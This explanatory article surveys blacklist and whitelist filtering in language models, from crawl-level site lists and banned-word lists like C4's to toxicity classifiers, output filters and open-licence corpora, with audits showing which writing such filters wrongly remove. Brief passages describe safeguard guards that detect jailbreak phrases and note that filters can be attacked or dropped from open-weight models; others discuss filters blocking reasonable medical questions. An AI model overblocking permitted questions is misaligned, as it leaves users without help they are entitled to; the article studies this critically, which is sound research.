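# Blacklists and whitelists in language models: what filtering training data and answers achieves, where it fails, and when it is censorship

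## What are blacklist and whitelist filters, and where do they act on a language model?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, most of it copied from the web. It can then answer questions, translate and write. Filters control what enters the collection, what users may ask and which answers they see. The simplest filters are lists. A blacklist (or blocklist) blocks the words, people or sources on it and lets everything else through, while a whitelist (or allowlist) lets through only what is on it.

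Both terms are standard in computer security. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a blocklist as a documented list of specific elements that a policy blocks, and gives "blacklist" as the historical name. Its glossary describes whitelisting as a policy of "default deny all or allow by exception". The default matters most for things nobody has considered yet. If a new pornographic site opens tomorrow, a blacklist lets it through until someone adds it, while a whitelist keeps it out, along with a new medical journal that opened the same day. IEEE's *Blacklisting*, an explainer from the engineers' association, therefore calls blacklists easier to introduce step by step but structurally weaker. That judgement comes from network security, where one intruder can do more harm than turning away many visitors. Language models need an enormous amount of ordinary text, so the exclusions of a strict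 whitelist are a bigger drawback for their developers.

### Lists, classifiers and learned refusals

A list can match only the entries someone put on it. A classifier is a trained model that scores a text for a property, such as harmfulness, and the filter removes texts that score above a threshold the developer picks. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters, compares two lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, with classifiers that return a continuous score. The audit turns each score into a yes or no using the classifier's default threshold.

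Anyone with access to a blacklist can see which entry removed a text and delete that entry. A classifier can catch a threat that contains no banned word and allow a medical text that contains several. But its decisions depend on thousands or millions of numerical parameters, which makes the reasons for them harder to trace, and they reflect the judgements of the people who labelled its training examples.

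Refusals work differently from filters. After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers shape the model's behaviour through post-training, in which they can teach it to decline certain requests. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the model's parameters, so there is no list to read and no separate part to switch off.

One product can contain all three. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a guard with a keyword engine for slurs, patterns of personal data and known jailbreak phrases (wordings that trick a model past its safeguards). The guard also has three classifiers, for harmful, erotic and aggressive text. When a classifier flags text, the guard can also prompt the model to revise its answer or refuse. A user who receives no answer usually cannot tell which part was responsible.

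### One web page, from the crawl to the answer

Suppose a hospital publishes a page about examining one's breasts for lumps. A crawler, a program that copies websites, first has to copy the page. Most developers get at least some of their data from Common Crawl. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Common Crawl publishes monthly snapshots of part of the open web. Filtering at this stage applies to whole sites or single addresses. If the hospital's site blocks crawlers, the page is missing for every developer who uses that snapshot. A later crawl can still pick it up, but only for models not yet trained.

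Developers then clean the collected text, called the corpus, and many start with a blacklist of sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one that its maintainers originally intended for universities. It has about 4.6 million entries, nearly 99 percent of them adult sites. Falcon's developers tried it on 832 million pages, and it matched 0.73 percent of them. They then inspected by hand every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages, and found popular-culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. Fewer than a hundred domains were wrongly listed, but they accounted for a significant portion of what the list removed because each held thousands of pages. A blacklist can therefore remove a lot of legitimate text even when very few of its entries are wrong.

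A filter can also reject a page because of the words in its web address. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) applies a blacklist of sites and then checks addresses against three word lists. An entry on the first list counts only if hyphens or full stops separate it from the rest of the address. If "breast" were on that list, a hospital's page with an address ending in "breast-exam" would be rejected, whatever the page contained. An entry on the second list counts anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word. The third list requires two matches to reject a page. In a sample of 10,000 crawl files, the site blacklist removed 12,057 documents, and the three word lists removed 343, 2,545 and 396 respectively.

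Developers then filter the text itself. Some filters keep or drop whole documents. C4, a widely used cleaned crawl, relied partly on a dictionary of banned words to do this. OpenDCAI's *PresidioFilter* (2025), a privacy tool, counts names, email addresses, telephone numbers and similar details, and by default keeps a text with up to five of them. Other filters work on smaller units. Gowtham and colleagues remove single lines, such as cookie notices and menu entries, but drop the whole document if the cuts exceed 5 percent of its words. Mistakes at this stage are easy to repair before training begins, because the developer can correct the list and run the filter on the raw crawl again.

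During pretraining, filters can also act on single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes one at a time. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested two ways of doing this. Normally the model predicts each token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters according to the error. The first method, loss masking, skips that adjustment for unwanted tokens, but the model still reads them as context for what follows. The second method also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so they would have filtered out much of the hospital's page but kept its directions to the car park.

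The argument for filtering such small units is that models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up basic French from short French passages in English documents. Preventing this with a document filter would have meant throwing out a great deal of English text.

After pretraining, it is easier to correct for having removed too much data than too little. A developer who removed too much can supply some of the missing knowledge later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers already keep models up to date through further training and access to outside databases, without repeating pretraining. But if a developer removed too little, the model may have learned an unwanted capability, and according to Rathi and Radford, capabilities are extremely hard to remove from a pretrained model. Repeating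 pretraining would solve both problems, but for a leading model it takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more.

In post-training, a filter usually keeps or discards one example at a time, such as a question paired with a good answer. A developer might turn the hospital's page into such a pair, and a filter might then discard it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes classifiers that remove child abuse content, personal data and copyrighted text from this material. A developer can use a larger and slower classifier here than in live conversations, because no user is waiting for a reply. Correcting an error means repeating some of the post-training, which takes far less computing power than pretraining.

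The remaining filters act when someone uses the model. A woman who has found a lump types a question, and an input filter checks her message before the model receives it. The system may then fetch web pages for the model to read while it answers, which is called retrieval. The operator can block some sites or allow only approved ones, so this filter, like the corpus filter, acts on sites or documents. Retrieval can bring back the hospital's page even if the corpus filter removed it years earlier, but it can also bring back text that the developer never wanted the model to see. Finally, an output filter checks the answer as a whole or looks for a particular sentence, word or name in it.

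The operator can change any of these live filters in a day, but the change helps only later users. It doesn't help the woman who received no answer, and it can't take back a dangerous answer that slipped through. Bengio and colleagues rate such content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. They also depend on the operator's control of the system, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without the separate filters. The downloaded model will still lack whatever was left out of its pretraining until someone trains it on that material.

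### How word matching goes wrong

RISKS Digest (1996), a forum on computer failures, reported that Doug Blackie could not register with the internet provider AOL. The registration program rejected the name of his home town, Scunthorpe, because it contains an obscene word. AOL staff eventually registered him as a resident of "Sconthorpe". Engineers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

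The Scunthorpe case is the best-known failure of word matching, but there was an earlier one. A few months before, AOL had banned the word "breast", and it withdrew the ban after several days of protest by breast cancer patients, according to the American Civil Liberties Union bulletin *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995). The Scunthorpe filter matched a banned word inside the town's name, whereas the patients had used the banned word itself in a sense AOL had not considered.

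Substring matching, which looks for the listed letters anywhere, causes the first error. Language Log's *Taboo toponymy*, a linguist's post about offensive-looking place names, calls it much more dangerous than searching for whole words. Whole-word matching fixes the Scunthorpe problem but doesn't help the patients. Threshold matching is meant to help them by allowing a certain number of listed words.

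OpenDCAI's *BlocklistFilter* (2025) is a tool with 403 English entries. Substring matching would reject a sentence about frog anatomy that mentions anal glands, and also a sentence about the "analysis" of frogs, because both contain "anal". Whole-word matching would reject only the first. With a threshold that allows one listed word, both sentences would pass, but a line of abuse with three listed words would still be rejected.

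The threshold lets through a short insult with a single slur, but removes a whole textbook on frog anatomy because the count isn't adjusted for length. If the program splits text only at spaces, it also misses "shit!", because the attached exclamation mark prevents a match with the listed word. Some developers therefore use the count only to select texts for a closer look. In one version of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a document goes to a classifier once it contains two listed terms, instead of being deleted.

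### Precision, recall and rare targets

A false positive is a harmless text that a filter treats as unwanted. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless texts that suffer this fate. Recall is the share of all unwanted texts that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the removed texts that were in fact unwanted:

precision = unwanted texts removed ÷ all texts removed

A filter can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but still have low precision. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 documents are harmful, a filter with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate removes 950 harmful documents and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 8.7 percent of the 10,940 documents removed are harmful.

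Suppose a second check of those 10,940 documents confirms 95 percent of the true hits and clears 95 percent of the false ones.

| | First filter alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 950 | about 903 |
| Harmless documents removed | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Harmful documents left in | 50 | about 97 |
| Precision | 8.7% | about 64% |
| Recall | 95% | about 90% |

The second check restores about 9,500 harmless documents but nearly doubles the number of harmful ones that get through. It may do worse in practice, because it reviews only documents that the first filter flagged, and both filters are likely to misclassify a harmless virology paper that resembles a dangerous one.

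The first filter has low precision because harmful documents are rare. If half of the million documents were harmful, the same filter would reach a precision of 99 percent. With only 1,000 harmful documents in a million, it would need a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent to reach even 50 percent. *PLLuM* tested its classifier for harmful text on 3,441 neutral and 3,461 unsafe examples, but no ordinary web crawl is so evenly split. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to the classifier's precision on a crawl.

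The effect of low precision depends on where the filter acts. In the corpus, the 9,990 lost documents are 1 percent of the harmless text, and losing them would hardly affect the model if they were a random sample. But they seldom are, and if most of them concern medicine or sex education, the model loses a large part of the text on one subject. In a live chatbot, each false positive leaves someone's reasonable question unanswered. A developer who is more worried about harmful texts getting through can lower the classifier's threshold, which raises recall but lowers precision.

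### Why developers filter

The main reasons for filtering call for different lists and tolerate different errors.

- Offence: web crawls contain a good deal of hate speech and sexually explicit text, as Ziems and colleagues note, and developers do not want a model to reproduce it.
- Danger: some knowledge serves both good and harmful ends, and a model trained on virology papers may be better able to help with either.
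- Privacy: a model can repeat names, addresses and telephone numbers that it met in training.
- Copyright: developers try to leave out protected works, where they can detect them.
- Law: some material, above all images and descriptions of child sexual abuse, can be illegal to hold or to produce.
- Politics: a government, or a company that wants to stay on good terms with one, may want certain names, events and criticisms kept out of the answers.

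## How accurate are banned-word lists on training text, and whose writing do they remove?

The most influential word list in language modelling is Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). The company, which sells stock photographs, made it to keep rude words out of the suggestions that appear as customers type in its search box. The list covers more than two dozen languages, and anyone may copy or extend it. Shutterstock concedes in the introduction that the choice of words is subjective, and gives the test it used: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A wrong entry does little harm in search suggestions, because customers can still type the word themselves.

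Google researchers then used Shutterstock's list to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. They started from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, documents of fewer than five sentences, and documents that a language detector rated less than 99 percent likely to be English. They also deleted every document that contained any word on the list. C4 became training text for Google's T5 and, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), for the later models Gopher and Chinchilla.

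*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 made with and without the list. Filtering with the list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 7.6 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, while those that remained averaged roughly 430. Longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word.

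### What the C4 list removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and used a program to sort them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Most of what the list removed was therefore not pornography. The 31 percent only approximates the list's precision, because C4's builders also wanted to remove hateful and obscene text, which could be in any cluster.

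The researchers then searched for 22 patterns of words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. For each they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two things occur together more often than chance would predict:

PMI(term, removal) = log [ P(term and removal) ÷ (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

The score is zero if the list removes documents with the term at the same rate as documents in general, and it is higher for terms that better predict removal. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", scored higher than words for racial and ethnic groups. Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 percent of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. If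 the list was meant to remove sexual content, most of these removals were correct. But the sample is so small that either percentage could be off by more than ten points.

The largest differences were between dialects. The audit used a model that other researchers had trained on US census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. It estimates whether a document's wording is closest to African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a remaining category. The list removed 42 percent of the documents that the model assigned to African American English and 32 percent of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2 percent of the White-aligned documents and 7.2 percent of the rest. In the finished corpus, 97.8 percent of documents were White-aligned and 0.07 percent were in African American English.

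The reliability of these figures depends on the dialect model, which Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) checked in *Data Caricatures*. Using the same model, they counted 447,032 documents in African American English without the list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37 percent. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics then reviewed 1,054 texts. They found identifiable features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the model had given a 50 to 60 percent probability of being African American English, but in only 23 percent of those it had rated above 90 percent. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Such pages may contain listed words for reasons unrelated to dialect, so the 42 percent may overstate the list's effect on African American English.

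The direction of the effect looks correct, however. Deas and colleagues used a separate program to detect 17 grammatical constructions of African American English, and the list made all of them rarer. It also changed their relative frequency. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common construction before filtering but became far rarer afterward.

Putting all the removed text back would not necessarily give a model a fair picture of how Black Americans speak. Some of the text in C4 that resembles African American English is hip-hop lyrics, and some such text in the corpora comes from companies' social media accounts. Deas and colleagues conclude that more than a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to produce, but their three annotators hardly agreed on which ones. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance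 and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.19 on appropriateness and -0.02 on whether a text was stereotypical.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared the C4 list with six other filters on newer text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. A program picked out people's names and looked them up, through Wikipedia, in a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people. They sorted these into Western and post-colonial men and women, and counted minorities such as African Americans as post-colonial.

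Two of the filters were word lists: the C4 list and a list of slurs derived from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. Three were toxicity classifiers: Google's Perspective, the open-source profanity-check, and a FastText model used in making Dolma, an open corpus. The last two were quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a reference collection. One used Wikipedia as its reference and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

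| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| FastText (Dolma) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
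| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men. The other list and the classifiers also removed more women than men, except that Perspective showed no difference between post-colonial men and women. Part of the gap comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed, but it is not among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. Men's occupations were much the same in the removed mentions as in the rest.

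Filtering has little effect on the overall gender balance. Women made up 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering, and by the table's rates they would make up 21.2 percent after the C4 list was applied. Most of the imbalance was already on the web, or in Wikipedia, which the researchers needed to identify people and which covers more men than women. But the researchers removed single sentences, while C4's rule deletes any page containing a listed word, so losses under that rule would be higher for everyone.

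The quality filters removed far more text and more men than women, but they are no substitute for a toxicity filter. They kept a larger share of the sentences that a list or toxicity classifier had flagged than of all sentences. The Wikipedia filter kept about 90 percent of flagged sentences and 85 percent of all sentences, while the OpenWebText filter kept 69 percent and 55 percent. This may be partly because well-written novels, news and film criticism can contain words that trip a toxicity filter.

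Even filters with the same stated purpose removed different text. The five most frequent matches for the C4 list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" was probably so frequent partly because it is also a man's name, and every sentence in the experiment named a person. For the slur list, the top five were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". The C4 list thus mainly catches pornography, while the slur list catches racial language, including a good deal of history, and apparently some text about marriages.

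The classifiers differed too, even though Perspective and profanity-check both used a cut-off of 80 percent toxicity probability. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90 percent of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8 percent of those that FastText flagged. Swapping one toxicity classifier for another therefore changes which texts are removed as well as how many.

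### Hate without slurs, and slurs without hate

Word lists miss hatred expressed in ordinary words. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) give "Social justice warriors hate the white race" as an example of white supremacist rhetoric. No word in it would normally appear on a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues also mention innuendo and microaggressions (small everyday slights), forms of hostility that need no bad words.

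This weakness affects some groups more than others. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited a moderation system on the live-streaming service Twitch that blocks messages containing certain words before any further analysis. The messages blocked this way often contained the best-known slur for Black people. The word filter caught 37.4 percent of the hate speech against Black people that the system detected, but only 8.6 percent of that against Muslims and 6.1 percent of that against Jews. Hatred of Muslims and Jews got through the filter more often because it rarely used a listed term.

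Lists also flag harmless text, as happened to breast cancer patients on AOL. Arnett and colleagues found "bitch" many times in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always referred to a dog or another female animal. Court reports quote what a defendant shouted, and scholars discuss slurs to explain them. Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is less offensive when a member of the group it targets uses it. A list has no information about the speaker, which is one reason it can remove a community's own conversation along with the abuse against it.

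For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters had flagged. One of these, apparently from a film review, praises "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen" as the most compelling characters. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the share of flagged sentences that people would remove may well be higher than 11.5 percent in ordinary text. The students also judged each sentence on its own, and their agreement with each other was only moderate.

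The same audit compared mentions of transgender and cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). The C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of the transgender mentions and 48.5 percent of the cisgender ones. These rates are high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. They show which filter flags transgender mentions, not the share of all such sentences that C4 would lose. The Hatebase slur list flagged a smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5 percent) than cisgender ones (5.7 percent) because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

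### From lists to classifiers

For ROOTS, the corpus used to train the BLOOM model, developers still used a word list but removed only texts with a high proportion of words typical of pornographic spam, so a long article was not removed for containing one such word. Other developers turned to classifiers. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, which introduces a classifier called HarmFormer, separates "topical" from "toxic" pages by their intent, whereas a word list can at best identify the topic.

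Ngo and colleagues built an early filter of this kind. They wrote short phrases expressing the views they wanted to remove, then used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to calculate how likely each phrase was to follow the opening of each document. If a racist slogan fits naturally after a page's opening, the page probably expresses similar views. Eleven people checked the results and found that 9.43 percent of the documents proposed for removal were harmful, against 0.66 percent of those proposed for keeping. But 83.16 percent of the proposed removals were harmless, and another 5.86 percent discussed or opposed hateful views. This is the rare-target problem again, since understanding context does not by itself produce high precision when few documents are harmful. The researchers then chose a stricter cut-off that removed only 3.7 percent of the corpus.

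Classifiers can also have the same bias as lists, because they learn from human labels and the words that appear alongside them. If most training examples that mention gay people are abusive, the classifier learns to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, reports that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in all five datasets they tested. The review also cites evidence that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. It also covers a study in which a widely used toxicity service scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than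 those of white nationalists.

That research mostly concerns tweets, but Deas and colleagues found a similar pattern in filters for training text. They tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English, especially in social media posts and song lyrics. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, compared the scores that Dolma's filters gave to slang terms with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted those terms. The model was better at predicting terms that scored high for quality, but its performance had no significant relationship with the toxicity scores. This is a correlation in one small model, but it suggests that a developer who replaces a word list with a fairer toxicity classifier could still lose the same slang to a quality filter.

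### Rewriting instead of deleting

Arnett and colleagues needed to keep most of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, because such text is scarce. An existing toxicity classifier did badly on this text. It gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army".

They therefore had Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, label two million passages in about nine European languages. It scored each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The prompt set a high bar for a score of 3. Human annotators labelled only 15 passages as a standard of comparison, and ignored slurs so that single words would not determine the score. The resulting dataset, ToxicCommons, was used to train a much smaller classifier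 called Celadon.

Celadon matched Llama's score for disability prejudice in 98.5 percent of test passages. But 97.9 percent of the training passages scored 0 in that category, so a program that always answered 0 would do nearly as well. Arnett and colleagues therefore prefer a weighted accuracy that accounts for the uneven distribution of scores, which was between 70 and 75 percent in every category. This weighted accuracy measures agreement with Llama, and Celadon may have copied Llama's biases.

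If the five scores total 3 or less and none of them is a 3, the passage stays as it is. If they total 4 to 6, or one score is 3 and the rest are 0, Llama writes a content warning for it. If they total 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of its style and context as possible. This saves text that a C4-style rule would delete, but a historical document that Llama has rewritten is no longer evidence of what people wrote at the time.

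Developers have since used the labels to filter modern web text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages that were trained partly on this dataset. The model's developers removed the 5 percent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. A fixed share is easy to apply, but it removes the same proportion of text from a language with little toxic material as from one with a lot. The dataset's examples from old books and newspapers may also be a poor guide to toxicity on the web, just as classifiers trained on web text were a poor guide to old newspapers. Even when filtering does produce a cleaner corpus, the model trained on it does not automatically behave better.

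### What still speaks for lists

Word lists are cheap and fast. Even *Negative words can be harmful*, a researcher's blog post that urges developers to stop using the C4 list, grants that lists are convenient and easy to apply to trillions of tokens. But filtering with a model has become much cheaper. On one high-end Nvidia chip, Celadon scored 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama took 205. At those speeds, and with texts of similar length, scoring the 395 million documents in the version of C4 made without the list would take Llama about a year and a half and Celadon about two weeks. A list needs no such chip, but two weeks on one chip is a trivial expense for a company that trains large models.

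The better argument for word lists is that outsiders can inspect them. Ngo and colleagues started from a published list of bad words that included "asian" and "canadian", and they noticed and removed such entries. With a commercial classifier such as Perspective, outsiders cannot reproduce the decisions. Dodge and colleagues could measure what the C4 list removed because the list, the crawl and the other filtering rules were all public. They still advised against using such lists on web text. As a compromise, Ngo and colleagues suggest using a narrower list for the most explicit words and a model for the rest.

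These advantages disappear if developers keep their filters secret. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and corpora, and found eight approaches to harmful text. These include using only trusted sources, blacklisting websites, matching words, running toxicity classifiers and citing a company's safety policy without explaining it. The earliest reports, such as the one on BERT, describe no filter against harmful content. Developers of a second generation, including C4, published their methods and often their data. Most later reports disclose less, though those on Dolma and RefinedWeb are among the exceptions. In its report on Gemma, Google says only that the filters include "both heuristics and model-based classifiers". The survey found no mention of such filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, so outsiders cannot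 tell whether their developers used a word list or, if they did, whose writing it removed.

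## Is it better to choose sources than to remove words?

A developer can also keep or drop a page based on the site it comes from. A program can apply a list of sites before doing any computationally heavy work on the text, and pages from an approved medical site can stay in whatever words they contain. But a single entry applies to everything a site publishes.

### Blacklists of websites

According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Falcon's developers identified adult sites only by their addresses to avoid the false positives of word lists and classifiers. They used ten categories of the UT1 blacklist. Besides adult sites, these contain some 42,000 phishing and malware sites, 3,829 dating sites and 1,365 online casinos, but only 390 hate and racism sites, too few to do much about racist text on the web. Arnett and colleagues similarly argue that site blacklists may reduce pornography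 but do not directly address other toxic text.

The developers also blocked Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub, though they had no objection to the content. They wanted to test how well ordinary web text would do on its own, and they expected others to add the well-known sources separately.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) applied part of the same procedure, including a blacklist of adult sites, to 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. After further filtering and removing duplicates, they had 15 trillion tokens of English text. Gowtham and colleagues still used UT1 in 2026 and matched only the registered domain, the part of the address that a site's owner pays for. This removed 0.26 percent of their material.

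Blocking whole domains removes harmless pages when many people publish on one site. If a blogging platform is listed because some of its blogs are pornographic, its cookery and chemistry blogs disappear too. In the RefinedWeb trial, the most frequently matched entry covered 79,000 pages. The developers caught the worst mistakes by checking by hand, but this could not reveal small sites that were wrongly listed.

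### Whitelists from BERT to Common Corpus

Some early language models learned from only a few trusted collections. Google trained BERT, released in 2018, on Wikipedia and a collection of novels called BookCorpus, as Stranisci and Hardmeier note. Approval did not mean much in the case of BookCorpus. It consists of 7,185 self-published novels, and critics have faulted it for copyright violations and poor quality control, according to Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*

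For GPT-2, OpenAI let the users of Reddit, a discussion site, choose the training pages. It used pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, excluding Wikipedia. OpenAI did not release this text, but Gururangan and colleagues examined an open replica, OpenWebText. One percent of its 311,000 domains supplied 75 percent of the documents, and the largest contributors were mostly British and American news outlets. Reddit's users were also younger and more often male than the public. In 2016, 71 percent were male and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29.

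BigScience, a year-long collaboration with over a thousand participants, asked language communities to choose sources for ROOTS, the training corpus of the language model BLOOM. ROOTS contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), participants catalogued 252 sources at events with local research groups and separately proposed 456 websites. Together these yielded 614 different domain names, and the organisers obtained text from 539 of them through Common Crawl. After cleaning the text, they dropped every domain with less than 2 megabytes, which left 147 collections. Small sites were therefore the most likely to be dropped from a list that participants had drawn up partly for geographical diversity.

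The chosen sources made up 62 percent of ROOTS. The rest came from OSCAR, a web crawl that the organisers filtered with the help of native speakers. They included it partly because leaving out crawled text might have made comparisons with earlier models invalid. Despite this effort, African languages contributed only 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 1,322 for the languages of Eurasia. Inviting communities to choose sources cannot by itself make up for a shortage of digital text.

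More recent whitelists select by copyright. They admit works in the public domain, where copyright has expired or never applied, and works under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, government documents and computer code. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons licence markers. This produced many false positives, since a page may carry a marker for only one photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those whose entire content was openly licensed.

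Licence labels can also be false. Kandpal and colleagues call it "license laundering" when someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. To avoid this, they excluded both the OpenAlex catalogue of scientific papers and a collection of YouTube transcripts. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) includes both. Two whitelists with nearly the same admission rule can therefore admit different sources, because their makers trust different people to apply the rule.

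Common Corpus contains about 2 trillion tokens, with at least 10 billion in each of nine languages. Much of it is text that ordinary web crawls miss, such as scanned books, old newspapers and long PDF reports. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less than 1 percent of the domain names overlapped. But they concede that their corpus alone is suitable only for small models, since recent models have trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

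### How models trained on chosen sources perform

Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The table shows their average scores and their results on two of the benchmarks. ARC consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description of everyday activity. The Pile is an older mixture of 22 sources, many of them copyrighted.

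| Training text | How developers selected it | Average | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | Open licence or public domain | 37.6 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| The Pile | Chosen sources, any copyright status | 39.6 | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| Common Pile | Open licence or public domain | 40.8 | 38.0 | 39.9 |
| OSCAR | Web crawl, little filtering | 40.9 | 35.4 | 40.8 |
| FineWeb | Web crawl, heavy filtering | 43.7 | 38.0 | 48.2 |

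The Common Pile did as well as FineWeb on science questions but much worse on everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues point to earlier research that found scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport. The Common Pile contains little of this text because people rarely attach an open licence to, for example, a post about repairing a bicycle. Common Corpus probably did worse in this comparison because the benchmarks are in English and much of its text is not.

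The researchers then trained larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters. After 1 trillion tokens, Comma averaged 54.7 on eleven benchmarks, against 53.4 for Meta's first Llama model of the same size and training length. After 2 trillion tokens it reached 57.4, against 55.8 for Llama 2. Without the two programming tests, Llama would lead by about 1 point in the first comparison and 1.5 in the second. The whitelisted sources contained too little text for the longer training run, so the researchers repeated some of them up to 16 times. Qwen3, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 71.3.

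Langlais and colleagues tested models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Both did well at recognising grammatical sentences in many languages, and the larger model scored 0.797, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 at 0.799. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the larger model scored 0.526 and Gemma scored 0.594. Guessing would score 0.5.

Restricting a corpus to open licences thus modestly reduces performance at these sizes, mostly on everyday knowledge. But little evidence suggests that choosing sources makes a model more capable. Falcon's developers challenged that belief in 2023, when their models trained on filtered web text alone outperformed models trained on The Pile. The best-performing corpus in the table also comes from the open web. The advantage of the open-licence corpora is legal and practical, because their makers can publish the text and anyone can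 check what a model learned from.

### Classifiers as soft whitelists

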